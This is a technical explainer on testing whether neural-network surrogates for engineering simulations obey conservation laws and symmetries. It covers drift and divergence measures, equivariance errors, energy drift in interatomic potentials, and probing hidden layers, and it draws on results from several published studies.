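# Checking what engineering neural surrogates learned against known physical laws

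## Surrogates, physical laws and what a check compares

Engineers use computer simulations to predict how air flows over a wing, how a metal part deforms under load or how rain turns into river flow. The simulation program, or solver, divides space into cells and time into short steps, and computes each step from the one before. Fine grids make this slow, and design work repeats similar calculations many times with slightly different shapes and settings. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to replace the slow calculation. It learns from stored solver runs, the governing equation or both, and then gives answers much faster. Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, reported that their surrogates ran 10 to 100 times faster than the solvers that had produced the training data. For another kind of network, the neural operator,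 Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, put typical speedups at 100 to 1,000,000 times.

Unlike most neural networks, a surrogate is usually meant to learn a rule that someone can write down, such as that mass stays constant or that stress in a steel bar grows in proportion to stretch. A tester can therefore compare that rule with the network's predictions or with the numbers in its hidden layers, which lie between input and output.

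### What goes in and what comes out

In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained networks to advance a flow by one time step. (A PDE, or partial differential equation, relates a field's rates of change in space and time.) The flow was two-dimensional decaying turbulence, in which eddies merge and the motion slowly smooths out. The input is a snapshot of the two velocity components on a 48 × 48 grid, about 4,600 numbers, and the output is the same quantities 0.84 seconds later. In symbols, w(t + Δt) = G[w(t)], where w is the velocity field and G is the update rule that the network approximates. The reference solver used a 576 × 576 grid and 44-millisecond steps, so one pass through the network replaces about nineteen solver steps on a grid with 144 times as many cells.

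Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − reference)² over all cells. To predict a minute of flow, the user feeds the output back in as the next input about seventy times. This is called a rollout, and each step's error becomes part of the next step's input.

Other surrogates have different inputs and outputs. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and returns the value of the field there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, demonstrated the method on Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx = 0, a simplified equation of fluid motion in which the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and along x. Differentiating the network gives the left-hand side at any point, and its difference from zero is the residual. Their training loss adds the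 mean squared residual at 10,000 points to the mean squared error at 100 points where the initial and boundary conditions fix the solution. Training needs no solver run, but Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* that a PINN typically solves a single instance of a problem, so a new starting condition requires new training.

A neural operator learns a whole family of solutions. It takes in a function, such as the current temperature along a rod, and returns another function, such as the temperature later, which the user can evaluate on any grid. The Fourier neural operator is the most widely used kind. In each layer, it splits a field into waves, multiplies the coefficients of the longer waves by learned matrices and adds the waves back together. Researchers disagree about whether the answers stay accurate on grids finer than those used in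 training. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) found in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* that they do not, unless the training data mix several resolutions. Duruisseaux and colleagues attribute many negative results about Fourier operators to poor settings, such as keeping too many waves.

Engineering meshes are often irregular, fine near a wing tip and coarse far away, and a graph network can work on them directly. In the version by Pfaff and colleagues, each mesh point becomes a node and each mesh line an edge. Small networks compute a message along every edge from the values at its two ends, and each node adds up the messages it receives. This process repeats for several rounds. A final network then converts each node's state into a rate of change, such as the change in momentum of water flowing round a cylinder.

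A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Engineers use it when a system's response depends on its history, as in soils, metals and river catchments. In the common LSTM (long short-term memory) design, the memory c follows c(t+1) = g·c(t) + i(t+1), where g is the fraction of the old memory kept, between 0 and 1, and i is the new content.

### The laws and quantities

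Under a conservation law, the amount of something in a place changes only by what flows in or out. For a density ρ and a flow J, the formula is ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·J. For example, the amount of water in a bathtub changes only through the tap and the drain, and stays fixed when both are shut.

If a system has a symmetry, transforming its starting state transforms the result in the same way: f(R w) = R f(w), where w is the starting state, f is the prediction and R is the transformation, such as a quarter turn. For example, ripples in a square basin spread the same way whether the basin faces north or east. For a velocity field, the turn must move each arrow to its new place and rotate the arrow too.

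Which laws hold depends on the system. A wave's momentum reverses when it bounces off a basin wall, so Huang and Greenberg could require conservation of mass but not of momentum in their shallow-water problem.

A constitutive model gives a material's stress (internal force per area) from its strain (relative stretch). In the simplest one, σ = E·ε with constant E, doubling the strain ε doubles the stress σ. A finite-element program simulates a solid by dividing it into small blocks. It evaluates the constitutive model at many points in every time step, so a fast replacement is attractive.

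In many materials, stress also depends on past deformation. A paper clip bent slightly springs back, but one bent further keeps a kink, so two clips with the same shape can hold different stresses if they were bent differently before. Models usually account for this with an internal variable, a quantity that represents the effect of the past on the present response. For the clip, it is the plastic strain εᵖ, the lasting part of the deformation. The rule becomes σ = E·(ε − εᵖ), with a further equation for how εᵖ grows. Arora, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention*, note that experiments typically cannot measure the relevant internal variables, so a network often has only strains and stresses to learn from.

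### Three claims about a surrogate

The statement that a network "learned the physics" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often offered for another.

The weakest claim is that a surrogate's outputs obey a law on the test data. For example, predicted mass stays constant on solver runs that were held back from training but otherwise resemble the training runs. The check needs a tolerance because the reference simulation runs on a finite grid and may itself violate the law slightly. The size of that violation is the fair tolerance for a network trained on the simulation's output.

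The claim that a surrogate's outputs obey the law in new conditions is a bigger one. Dai and colleagues list the usual changes in conditions: different material parameters or flow regimes, different shapes and boundaries, different grids, and longer rollouts. A law of nature holds under all these changes, so a network that had captured the law would pass a check wherever the law applies, while one that had only copied data that obey the law might not.

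The last claim is that the network represents the law's quantities in its hidden layers and uses them to compute its answer. Correct outputs do not imply this. Suppose one model of the paper clip stores εᵖ and another stores z = 3εᵖ and computes σ = E·(ε − z/3). Both give the same stress for every possible history, so no amount of strain and stress data can tell them apart. For networks built on an energy function, Raj, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws*, found that the learned internal variables are unique up to a linear transform, which can rescale the variables, as above, or mix them. So a claim that the hidden layer matches the physics has to mean that it matches up to such a transform. Raj, Cao and colleagues also warn that the internal variable may not correspond to a physical quantity. In metal plasticity it stands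 for plastic strain, but in viscoelasticity, the slow creep of materials such as polymers, it comes from approximating an integral and corresponds to nothing that an experiment could measure.

### Built in, penalised or learned

The meaning of a passed test depends on how the law got into the network. In *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics*, Yadav, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried two of the ways this can happen in one network, which predicts how a mixture of two substances separates. Here ψ is the local difference in the substances' densities, and ⟨ψ⟩ is its average over the grid, which must not change.

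To build the law in, they corrected the raw output f(ψ) at every step:

prediction = f(ψ) − ⟨f(ψ)⟩ + ⟨ψ⟩

With the correction, the average of the prediction equals the average of the input for any weights, even random ones. The penalised version drops the correction and instead adds α·(⟨prediction⟩ − ⟨reference⟩)² to the training loss, which discourages a wrong average during training but doesn't prevent one afterwards. In a long rollout, this version drifted from a 50:50 mixture to about 47.5:52.5. If α is zero, the network trains only on the data, so any conservation it shows is learned.

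PINNs penalise violations of a physical law by including its residual in their loss. Dai and colleagues warn that such penalties can be low on average even when the conditions are badly violated in a few places. Designers have the same choice with symmetries. They can tie the network's weights together so that rotating the input must rotate the output, or they can add rotated copies of the training data, from which the network may learn the symmetry. Huang and Greenberg describe the symmetry learned from rotated copies as imprecise and liable to fail outside the training data.

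Building a law into a surrogate is the safest option for the user, but checking that law then reveals the least about what the network learned, because the check cannot fail. Even a surrogate that returned its input unchanged would conserve mass, momentum and energy perfectly and respect every rotation. A built-in law may also guarantee less than its name suggests. The correction above adds the same constant to every cell, which makes the total correct but does not ensure that material moves from cell to neighbouring cell, as the formula with J requires. Some material could still vanish in one corner and reappear in another.

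### Tools for looking inside

Suppose a recurrent network predicts the stress in the paper clip well, and a tester wants to know whether its memory holds the plastic strain εᵖ. The tester can use a probe, a small and usually linear model that estimates a known quantity from the hidden activations, the numbers in the hidden layers. The tester runs many bending histories through the network, records the activations h, fits εᵖ ≈ a·h + b and tests the fit on new histories. A linear probe suits this problem because it can undo the kind of rescaling and mixing that Raj and colleagues found. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about εᵖ, but the network may not use it. The probe may recover εᵖ only because εᵖ correlates with something else that the network does use.

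An intervention can test whether the network uses the plastic strain εᵖ that a probe reads from its activations. The tester edits the activations so that the probe's reading increases by δ, then runs the rest of the network. The formula σ = E·(ε − εᵖ) predicts that the output stress will drop by E·δ. If the stress does not change, the network does not use what the probe reads.

Unlike both of those tools, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the tester to name the quantity in advance. This second network rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most coefficients at zero for any given input. Testers hope that each direction has a readable meaning, such as "close to a wall" or "material is yielding", but the training rewards a faithful and sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee physical meaning. Earlier work used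 simpler decompositions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics* (Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues, 2021) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to compare the memory of recurrent networks with known functions from mechanics.

These tools may reveal that a surrogate has learned a shortcut instead of the law, meaning a pattern in the training data that gives right answers there without following the physics. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, make this distinction between a network that learned the flow of blood in an artery and one that inferred it from the shape of the vessel.

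### Why average error does not decide

Papers on surrogates usually lead with average prediction error, and it is tempting to treat a very small one as proof of all three claims. A line of algebra shows the trouble with the mildest of them. Let e be the error in each of N equal cells and ē its average. Then

mean squared error = ē² + variance of e

while the error in total mass is proportional to N·ē alone. If the errors cancel across the grid, the total is exact. If they all lean the same way, the surrogate gains or loses mass, and the mean squared error can be identical.

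Real networks with similar prediction errors can differ widely in how well they obey a conservation law. On the shallow-water problem of Huang and Greenberg, one network without constraints and another with built-in mass conservation had normalised errors of 0.11 and 0.10 after a simulated hour, but their mass errors were 4.84 and 0.06, a factor of about eighty. The two also differed in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Prehn and Jung (2026), in *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures*, tested networks that predict how fine gratings scatter light. Their networks reached mean squared errors between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ both with and without built-in energy conservation, but the energy balance was off by about 10⁻⁶ with it and 10⁻² without it. Part of the difference between the 10⁻² energy error and the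 mean squared error comes from how the two are calculated. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁵ means a typical error near 0.003 in each number, and the energy check sums over many numbers and keeps the worst result. Still, a designer who saw only the mean squared error would not guess that the simulated grating created or destroyed a hundredth of the light. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) reports the same mismatch for electrical grids, with small voltage errors alongside real violations of the power balance, and calls it the "accuracy–consistency gap".

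The average error comes from test runs that resemble the training runs, so it gives no information about new conditions. A rollout is already a new condition, because the network soon receives its own outputs as inputs, and no solver would have produced them. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compares fourteen surrogates by their error on stored data and by how long each ran inside the simulation before failing. Among models of the same configuration, the error was no use for ranking them by how long they lasted.

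Average error is computed from a model's outputs alone, so it does not measure what the model stores internally. The paper-clip model that stores εᵖ and the one that stores 3εᵖ have exactly the same error. A network that follows a shortcut also has the same error, as long as the shortcut holds throughout the test set.

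## Testing whether predictions conserve mass, momentum and energy

A tester can check a conservation law with a total balance over the whole domain, such as all the water in a basin, or with a local balance for every cell. The local balance is stricter, because a surplus in one cell cannot offset a deficit in another.

The tester then uses the same code to compute the balance for the surrogate's prediction and the reference simulation. The reference's violation is the numerical floor, and only the excess above it counts as surrogate error. Finally, the tester repeats the calculation along a rollout, where small violations may cancel or accumulate.

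The reference data's own conservation error sets a floor for this test, and that floor can be high. *Predicting energy and structural response to force correction in molecular dynamics* (2026) describes a reference simulation of vibrating atoms whose total energy should stay constant. The energy varied by 0.123% of the energy put into the vibration with a time step of 1 femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and by 0.459% with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A surrogate whose energy varied by 0.4% would be no worse than the 2-femtosecond simulation. Data preparation can also raise the floor. Huang and Greenberg reduced their turbulence data to the network's coarser grid by averaging velocities over cell faces, which keeps the flow into and out of each large cell in balance. Careless averaging could have added false sources and sinks to the data, and the network could have learned them.

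When friction or plastic deformation turns mechanical energy into heat, the mechanical energy has to fall, so the tester checks that it decreases instead of staying constant. When no reference run exists, the residual of the governing equations can serve as an error estimate. Romor, Schussnig and colleagues (2026) found this for blood flow in the aorta in *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling*.

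### Three measures

For a total such as mass, the simplest measure is the relative drift

D(t) = [M(t) − M(0)] / M(0)

where M(t) is the sum over all cells at time t. If the boundary is open, the tester first subtracts the net inflow from M(t).

Energy needs another yardstick because its zero point is arbitrary. Measuring a pendulum's height from the ceiling instead of the floor changes E(0), and with an unlucky choice E(0) is zero and the relative drift is infinite. A safer measure is the spread within a trajectory,

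σ_E = √[ (1/T) Σ (E_t − Ē)² ]

where Ē is the mean energy over the trajectory's T steps. The tester can compare σ_E with the range of energies in the test set. The spread doesn't separate a harmless wobble from a steady drift, so it is worth plotting the energy as well. In a molecular simulation in *EquiFiLM* (2026), the energy wobbled within a band 0.18 meV per atom wide (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt), which came from the time-stepping method. Its mean drifted by only 0.004 meV per atom in 1.5 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

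For an incompressible fluid such as water, mass conservation means that as much flows into every cell as flows out. The net outflow per unit area is the divergence, ∇·u = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, where u and v are the velocity components. A normalised version is

δ = Δx · rms(∇·u) / rms(speed)

where Δx is the cell width and rms is the root mean square over the grid. If δ = 0.01, a typical cell creates or destroys about 1% of what flows through one of its faces. The tester has to compute the derivatives with the solver's own difference formula. With any other formula, even the solver's output shows some divergence.

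### How a small error changes a pendulum's energy

A pendulum of unit mass and length has the energy E = ω²/2 − g·cos θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, ω is the angular speed and g = 9.81. Small errors δθ and δω change the energy by roughly

ΔE ≈ ω·δω + g·sin θ·δθ

Suppose a pendulum's true state is θ = 0.5 and ω = 2, which gives E = −6.61. If a surrogate predicts both values 0.01 too high, the energy is off by 0.067, with 0.047 from the angle and 0.020 from the speed. If the speed is 0.01 too low instead, the two contributions partly cancel and the energy is off by 0.027. For a pendulum hanging still, both first-order contributions are zero, and the same errors change the energy by only 0.0005.

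Some errors don't change the energy. With δθ = 0.01 and δω = −0.0235, the two terms cancel exactly, because these errors shift the prediction to the state the pendulum reaches 0.005 seconds later. A surrogate whose predictions run slightly ahead in time therefore conserves energy even though every state it predicts is wrong.

### A ratio of 36,000

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) checked the energy in a surrogate's predictions for a pendulum, a thrown ball and a mass on a spring. The surrogate was a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce an answer. It generated the change in state over each 0.005-second step, and 200 steps made a one-second rollout. The pendulum had the lowest mean squared rollout error, at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, but also the largest energy spread relative to the reference. Its spread was 36,000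 times the reference value, compared with 23,000 times for the spring and 7,500 times for the ball.

These ratios are so large partly because the reference spread is almost zero. Bukowski and colleagues computed the ball and the spring from exact formulas and the pendulum with a very precise solver. For the pendulum, the solver's energy spread was 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the surrogate's was 0.023. Against a coarser solver with a spread of 10⁻³, the same surrogate's ratio would have been 23 instead of 36,000. Predictions for the ball had the largest energy spread of the three systems, 0.11, but the smallest ratio.

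It is better to compare the spread with the range of energies the pendulum could have. Its starting angles lay between −π/2 and π/2 and its starting speeds between −3 and 3, so its energy could be anything from −9.81 (hanging still) to 4.5 (horizontal at full speed). A spread of 0.023 is 0.16% of that range. It is also about what the formula for ΔE gives for a typical error of 0.018 in angle and speed, which corresponds to the mean squared error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ if that error is in the pendulum's own units.

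This result doesn't show that the surrogate conserves energy, because one second covers only about half of a back-and-forth swing. If the spread came from a steady drift, the energy changed by about 0.08 in that second and would be off by a third of the whole range after a minute. Random errors would partly cancel, so the total error would grow much more slowly. The spread alone is not enough to distinguish steady drift from random error, and each result comes from a single training run.

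A correction after every step also helped the surrogate conserve energy, by nudging the state back towards the starting value of a learned energy function. This function matched the true energy with an R² of at least 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match), but an R² of 0.9999 still leaves a typical error of 1% of the energies' standard deviation. If the starting states were spread evenly over the ranges above, that standard deviation is about 3.3, so the learned energy could be off by 0.03, more than the surrogate's whole energy spread. The correction may therefore have worked as intended but held a slightly wrong quantity constant.

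### Constant does not mean energy

Bukowski and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn the energy from trajectories alone. Their network f turns a state into a single number. The training loss penalises changes in f from one step to the next. It also penalises an f that has nearly the same value on all trajectories, since otherwise any constant would be a perfect solution. The resulting f was almost unrelated to the energy for the pendulum (R² = 0.0006) and the spring (R² = 0.0002), but R² was 0.71 for the ball. When the loss also included a weak term that matched f to the true energy at the start of each trajectory, R² rose to at least 0.996 on all three systems.

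Many quantities besides energy stay constant. If E is constant along a path, so is (E − c)² for any c, and for some values of c it has no correlation with E. A thrown ball's horizontal speed v_x also stays constant, as does x + v_x·v_y/g. The loss also compares states only 0.005 seconds apart, and almost any smooth function changes little in that time. A low R² could therefore mean either that f was constant but different from the energy, or that it merely changed slowly.

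A fairly high R² can mislead as well. In another version, f was a weighted sum of simple terms such as ω² and cos θ. After a short training run on the pendulum, f reached an R² of 0.78 but consisted mostly of the ω² term and lacked the potential energy. Longer training on more data added the cos θ term and raised R² to 0.9998.

Researchers who search data for unknown conservation laws face the same ambiguity. Some train a network to give a nearly constant output, as Bukowski and colleagues did, and others fit a sparse combination of terms from a fixed library. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method trains a small network from ten random starts, keeps the most constant result and searches for a formula for it. It then rejects any formula that varies too much along a trajectory or too little between trajectories. The test between trajectories removes trivial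 constants but doesn't distinguish E from (E − c)², so the method also relies on favoring simple formulas.

Ray tested the method on nine systems and reports a correct law for each of the four that have one and no law for the other five. The search had some guidance, because Ray supplied a library that included logarithms for a predator–prey model whose conserved quantity contains them. The five systems reported to have no law include a double pendulum and Burgers' equation. A double pendulum without friction conserves energy, and Burgers' equation on a periodic domain conserves the average of its field. Whether "no law" is correct for these two systems therefore depends on whether the pendulum had friction and on the boundary conditions used for Burgers' equation.

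Someone testing a surrogate usually knows the formula for the energy and doesn't need to search for a conserved quantity. A search could still help explain a failed check. The surrogate may conserve the energy of a slightly different system, such as a pendulum with the wrong gravitational acceleration, and a search of its rollouts might find that quantity.

### Waves in a closed basin

Huang and Greenberg's shallow-water problem is a good test of what exact mass conservation does for accuracy. A square patch of water 10 cm high collapses in a closed basin 1,000 km wide and 100 m deep, and the waves bounce off the walls. The network predicts the surface height ζ every five minutes, and a standard formula then gives the velocities. Huang and Greenberg build in mass conservation much as Yadav and colleagues did, by subtracting the mean from the network's raw update d:

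ζ(t + Δt) = ζ(t) + d − mean(d)

They trained six versions of one architecture with matching parameter counts. The versions differ in this correction and in the symmetries the design guarantees. Errors in the table are averages over 20 test runs, and "diverged" means at least some runs went to infinity.

| Built-in symmetry | Built-in mass conservation | Prediction error, 1 h | Mass error, 1 h | Prediction error, 25 h |
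|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | no | 0.14 | 11.7 | diverged |
| Shifts | yes | 0.10 | 0.06 | diverged |
| Shifts, quarter turns | no | 0.035 | 0.17 | diverged |
| Shifts, quarter turns | yes | 0.034 | 0.04 | 1,743 |
| Shifts, quarter turns, reflections | no | 0.045 | 2.95 | diverged |
| Shifts, quarter turns, reflections | yes | 0.032 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Only the networks with the correction conserved mass to within rounding error. One network without it came close, with a mass error of 0.17, but adding reflections to the same design raised the error to 2.95. A tester therefore can't assume that a network with the right symmetries will learn mass conservation from the data.

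In the first hour, the correction improved accuracy modestly and the symmetries improved it more. By 25 hours, only the network with everything built in still gave useful predictions. Exact mass conservation did not keep the other two corrected networks stable, because the correction fixes the average height of the surface but not the size of the waves. The water can rise by a kilometre in one place and sink by a kilometre in another while the total stays the same. A limit on the energy would prevent this. Wave energy grows with the square of the height, so the energy of a rise in one place adds to the energy of a fall in another instead of cancelling it.

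Huang and Greenberg also report errors in total energy, but these are probably not independent evidence, because they mostly reflect the mass errors. For each of the four networks with the largest mass errors at one hour, including two with other architectures, the energy error is about 3,900 times the mass error. This is likely because surplus water in a deep basin adds potential energy in proportion to its mass.

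### Turbulence without sources or sinks

In their turbulence problem, Huang and Greenberg could require a local balance. The network predicts a number a at every corner of the grid, and the change in velocity follows from the differences between corners:

u(t + Δt) = u(t) − ∂a/∂y,  v(t + Δt) = v(t) + ∂a/∂x

The change in divergence is −∂²a/∂x∂y + ∂²a/∂y∂x, which is zero for any a. On the grid, the flow through each face is the difference between the values of a at its two ends. Summing the flow over the four faces of a cell adds and subtracts each corner value once, so every cell balances exactly, whatever the network predicts. On a periodic grid, the changes also add up to zero, so total momentum stays constant.

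After 60 seconds, the normalised velocity error was 3.32 for the network with neither conservation laws nor symmetry under quarter turns and reflections. Conserving momentum reduced it to 2.16, and conserving both momentum and mass reduced it to 1.71. The error was 1.42 with the symmetries alone and 1.20 with the symmetries and both conservation laws. On the usual definition of this error, predicting the average velocity everywhere scores 1, so none of these networks still predicted the eddies' positions correctly. At this stage the constraints improved the general character of the flow. The fully constrained network came closest to the right mix of large and small eddies, even after its predictions had lost all correlation with the reference.

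Conservation of momentum had a much larger effect in a different architecture, where it alone reduced the error after 60 seconds from about 23,000 to 1.48. This prevented the kind of blow-up that occurred in the basin despite mass conservation. Huang and Greenberg say it remains unclear how constraints limit the build-up of errors.

### Forces that belong to no energy

In molecular dynamics, a program advances simulated atoms about a femtosecond at a time, recalculating the forces between them after every step. An interatomic potential is a surrogate that replaces the slow quantum-mechanical calculation of these forces. Many neural-network potentials predict the energy E of an arrangement of atoms and differentiate it to get the forces, F = −∇E. Others predict the forces directly, which takes one-third to one-half as much computation, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*.

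With directly predicted forces, however, the work done in moving atoms from one arrangement to another depends on the route, according to the same 2026 review. If the atoms follow a closed loop, the total work ∮F·dr should be zero. With these forces it may not be, and the simulation then gains or loses energy each time round.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured how far predicted forces are from being conservative, meaning derived from a potential energy. They used the Jacobian J, a table of how much each force component changes when each atomic coordinate changes, which is symmetric for conservative forces. Their measure λ = ‖J_anti‖/‖J‖ compares the size of the antisymmetric part with the whole, and ranges from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for a completely antisymmetric J. For liquid water, λ was 0.004 for their own direct-force network and between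 0.015 and 0.032 for three others.

Even a λ of 0.004 can cause a large energy error over many cycles. For example, if a spring pulls an atom with force −k·(x, y) and a weak sideways force c·(−y, x) always pushes it anticlockwise, then λ ≈ c/k. When the atom moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius r, its energy is kr² and the sideways force does work of 2πcr² per lap. With λ = 0.004, the atom gains 2.5% in energy per lap and doubles its energy in 28 laps.

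In a simulation that should have kept its energy constant, Bigi and colleagues' direct-force network heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, fast enough to take water from 300 kelvin past its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force network that was not trained on this water data, heated it ten times faster. With the conservative version of Bigi and colleagues' network, the temperature stayed near its starting value. This difference would have been hard to predict from the average force errors, which were 24.8 meV per ångström for the direct version and 19.4 for the conservative one.

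Many simulations include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature, and this can hide a failure to conserve energy. In a simulation using ORB with one thermostat, the average temperature was 1 degree too high, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. The tester should therefore switch the thermostat off before measuring energy drift. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) likewise warns against judging thermostatted simulations by energy conservation alone. It adds that a network can predict forces directly and still conserve energy if its design includes the necessary constraint.

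Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. A network supplies the faster-to-compute direct forces at every step and conservative forces at every eighth step as a correction. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends this idea with a separate fast network trained to imitate the conservative one.

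### When the drift test misleads

*MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the drift test on larger networks, comparing two versions of ORB that differ only in how they obtain the forces. In simulated silicon, the energy of the direct version rose by 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond, and that of the conservative version by 0.00008. The second figure required double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits. In single precision, which keeps about seven, rounding error increased the conservative version's drift more than a thousandfold, to 0.13.

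A small drift does not prove that the forces are conservative. EquiformerV2, another direct-force network in the *MatCalc* comparison, drifted by only 0.013 in silicon, a tenth of the conservative ORB's drift in single precision, but its forces differed from the slope of its own predicted energy by 0.065 eV per ångström. Rounding may account for some of that gap, since the conservative ORB showed 0.031 in the same test. Heat conduction, which depends on how forces change as atoms move, is better evidence. EquiformerV2 underestimated it by a factor of nine in the median crystal, while the conservative networks were typically within about 15%.

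In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) put 64 potentials through fourteen checks that need no reference calculation. They ran the same checks on the Lennard-Jones potential, which is conservative by definition, to find the numerical floor. One check scores from 0 to 1 how well the force along a stretched bond matches the slope of the energy. The version of ORB-v3 that predicts forces directly scored 0.21, and the conservative version scored 0.82. Other direct-force networks scored as low as 0.01, so the direct version of ORB-v3 seems to have learned a little about energy conservation from data.

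Another of their checks runs a simulation forwards, reverses all the velocities and tests whether the atoms return to where they started. The direct-force networks passed easily, but this doesn't show that they conserve energy, because the standard time-stepping method is reversible for any force that depends only on positions, conservative or not.

### What a built-in law proves

Even when the rule F = −∇E is built into a network, it guarantees energy conservation only if the energy E changes smoothly. In *From Evaluation to Design*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) discuss networks in which each atom interacts with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. When two neighbours swap places in the distance ranking, one can drop out of the calculation and the energy can jump, but the gradient contains no force to match the jump. Liu, Qu and colleagues replaced the abrupt selection with a gradual one.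 Conservation also depends on training. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), a half-trained network drifted over a hundred times more than the fully trained network with the same architecture.

A surrogate that derives its forces from a learned energy also conserves only that learned energy. Suppose a real spring has stiffness 1.18 and the surrogate's spring has stiffness 1. A unit mass starts at rest at x = 1. The surrogate keeps its own energy, v²/2 + x²/2, at exactly 0.5. But the true energy, v²/2 + 0.59x², starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.5 whenever the mass passes the middle. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, give the general rule:

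dE_true/dt = Σ vᵢ · (Fᵢ,surrogate − Fᵢ,true)

The true energy changes at the rate the force error does work on the moving atoms. Kang and colleagues tested an oscillator with these two stiffnesses and regularly adjusted the surrogate's force by a constant to match a new reference value. The force error stayed within its tolerance throughout, but the true energy rose by 52% on average.

A law that holds by design is not evidence of what a network learned, because an untrained network with random weights passes the same check. Building the law in can even remove the training signal for learning it. In Huang and Greenberg's basin, the training loss depends on the raw update d only through d − mean(d). If the network adds the same constant to d in every cell, the corrected prediction and the loss stay the same, so the loss does not push that constant towards zero. The surrogate would conserve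 mass even if the raw update added a metre of water across the whole basin every five minutes.

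## Testing symmetries and other known relations between inputs and outputs

A conservation check needs a formula for the conserved quantity. For a symmetry check, the tester needs only a transformation g, such as a rotation or a reflection, with a known effect on the true answer. The tester runs the surrogate f on an input x and on the transformed input gx, and computes the equivariance error:

equivariance error = ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

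Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The error is zero if the surrogate is equivariant, meaning it respects the symmetry exactly. The formula uses no reference solution, so the tester can compute the error for any input, as McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*.

### A car in a side wind

Suppose a surrogate predicts the drag and the side force on a mirror-symmetric car from the wind angle. Wind from the left is the mirror image of wind from the right, so the drag should stay the same and the side force should change sign. The numbers here are made up for illustration:

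| Wind angle | Predicted drag | Predicted side force |
|---|---|---|
| +10° | 400 N | 300 N |
| −10° | 410 N | −270 N |

The mirror image of the first prediction is (400, −300). The second prediction differs from it by (10, 30), which has length 31.6 N. Dividing this by the first prediction's length, 500 N, gives an equivariance error of 6.3%.

The equivariance error also gives a lower bound on the prediction error. If the true forces obey the symmetry, they cancel from f(gx) − g f(x), and only the errors of the two predictions remain. The magnitudes of those errors must add up to at least 31.6 N, so at least one prediction is off by 15.8 N or more. However, a low equivariance error does not imply accurate predictions, since a surrogate that always predicts twice the true force has an equivariance error of zero.

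On a grid, most rotations require interpolation, which adds error. McConkey and colleagues therefore use only the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, because these move every grid cell exactly onto another. The solver's own errors also depend on how the flow lines up with the grid, so the tester should test the solver with the same transformations to find the numerical floor.

This floor can rise during a rollout. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) describes a flow on a periodic square that starts out unchanged by quarter turns and reflections and should stay that way. Small asymmetries grow at up to 0.19 per unit time, or tenfold every 12 time units. Fourier neural operators without built-in symmetry lost the symmetry within a few time units. Even the exact solver gradually lost it in single precision, because rounding errors grew in the same way. An operator with built-in symmetry,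 run in double precision, kept the asymmetry at 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 200 steps.

### Small turns and the Lie derivative

The equivariance error shows that a network breaks a symmetry but not which layer is responsible. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, addressed this for image classifiers. Their test applies to transformations that can be arbitrarily small, such as a turn g_t through an angle t:

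Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0

The test rotates the input slightly, runs the network on it, rotates the prediction back and measures how fast the result changes with the angle. For an equivariant network, this rate is zero. The test does not work for the car's mirror symmetry, because a reflection cannot be made gradually.

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. If layer h feeds into layer f, then

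L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

where df is the derivative of f at h(x). Each layer therefore contributes its own error, which the later layers amplify or shrink. For example, if the first layer contributes 0.10, and the second triples it and adds −0.05 of its own, the total is 0.25. Contributions can cancel, so a layer with a large one may do little harm.

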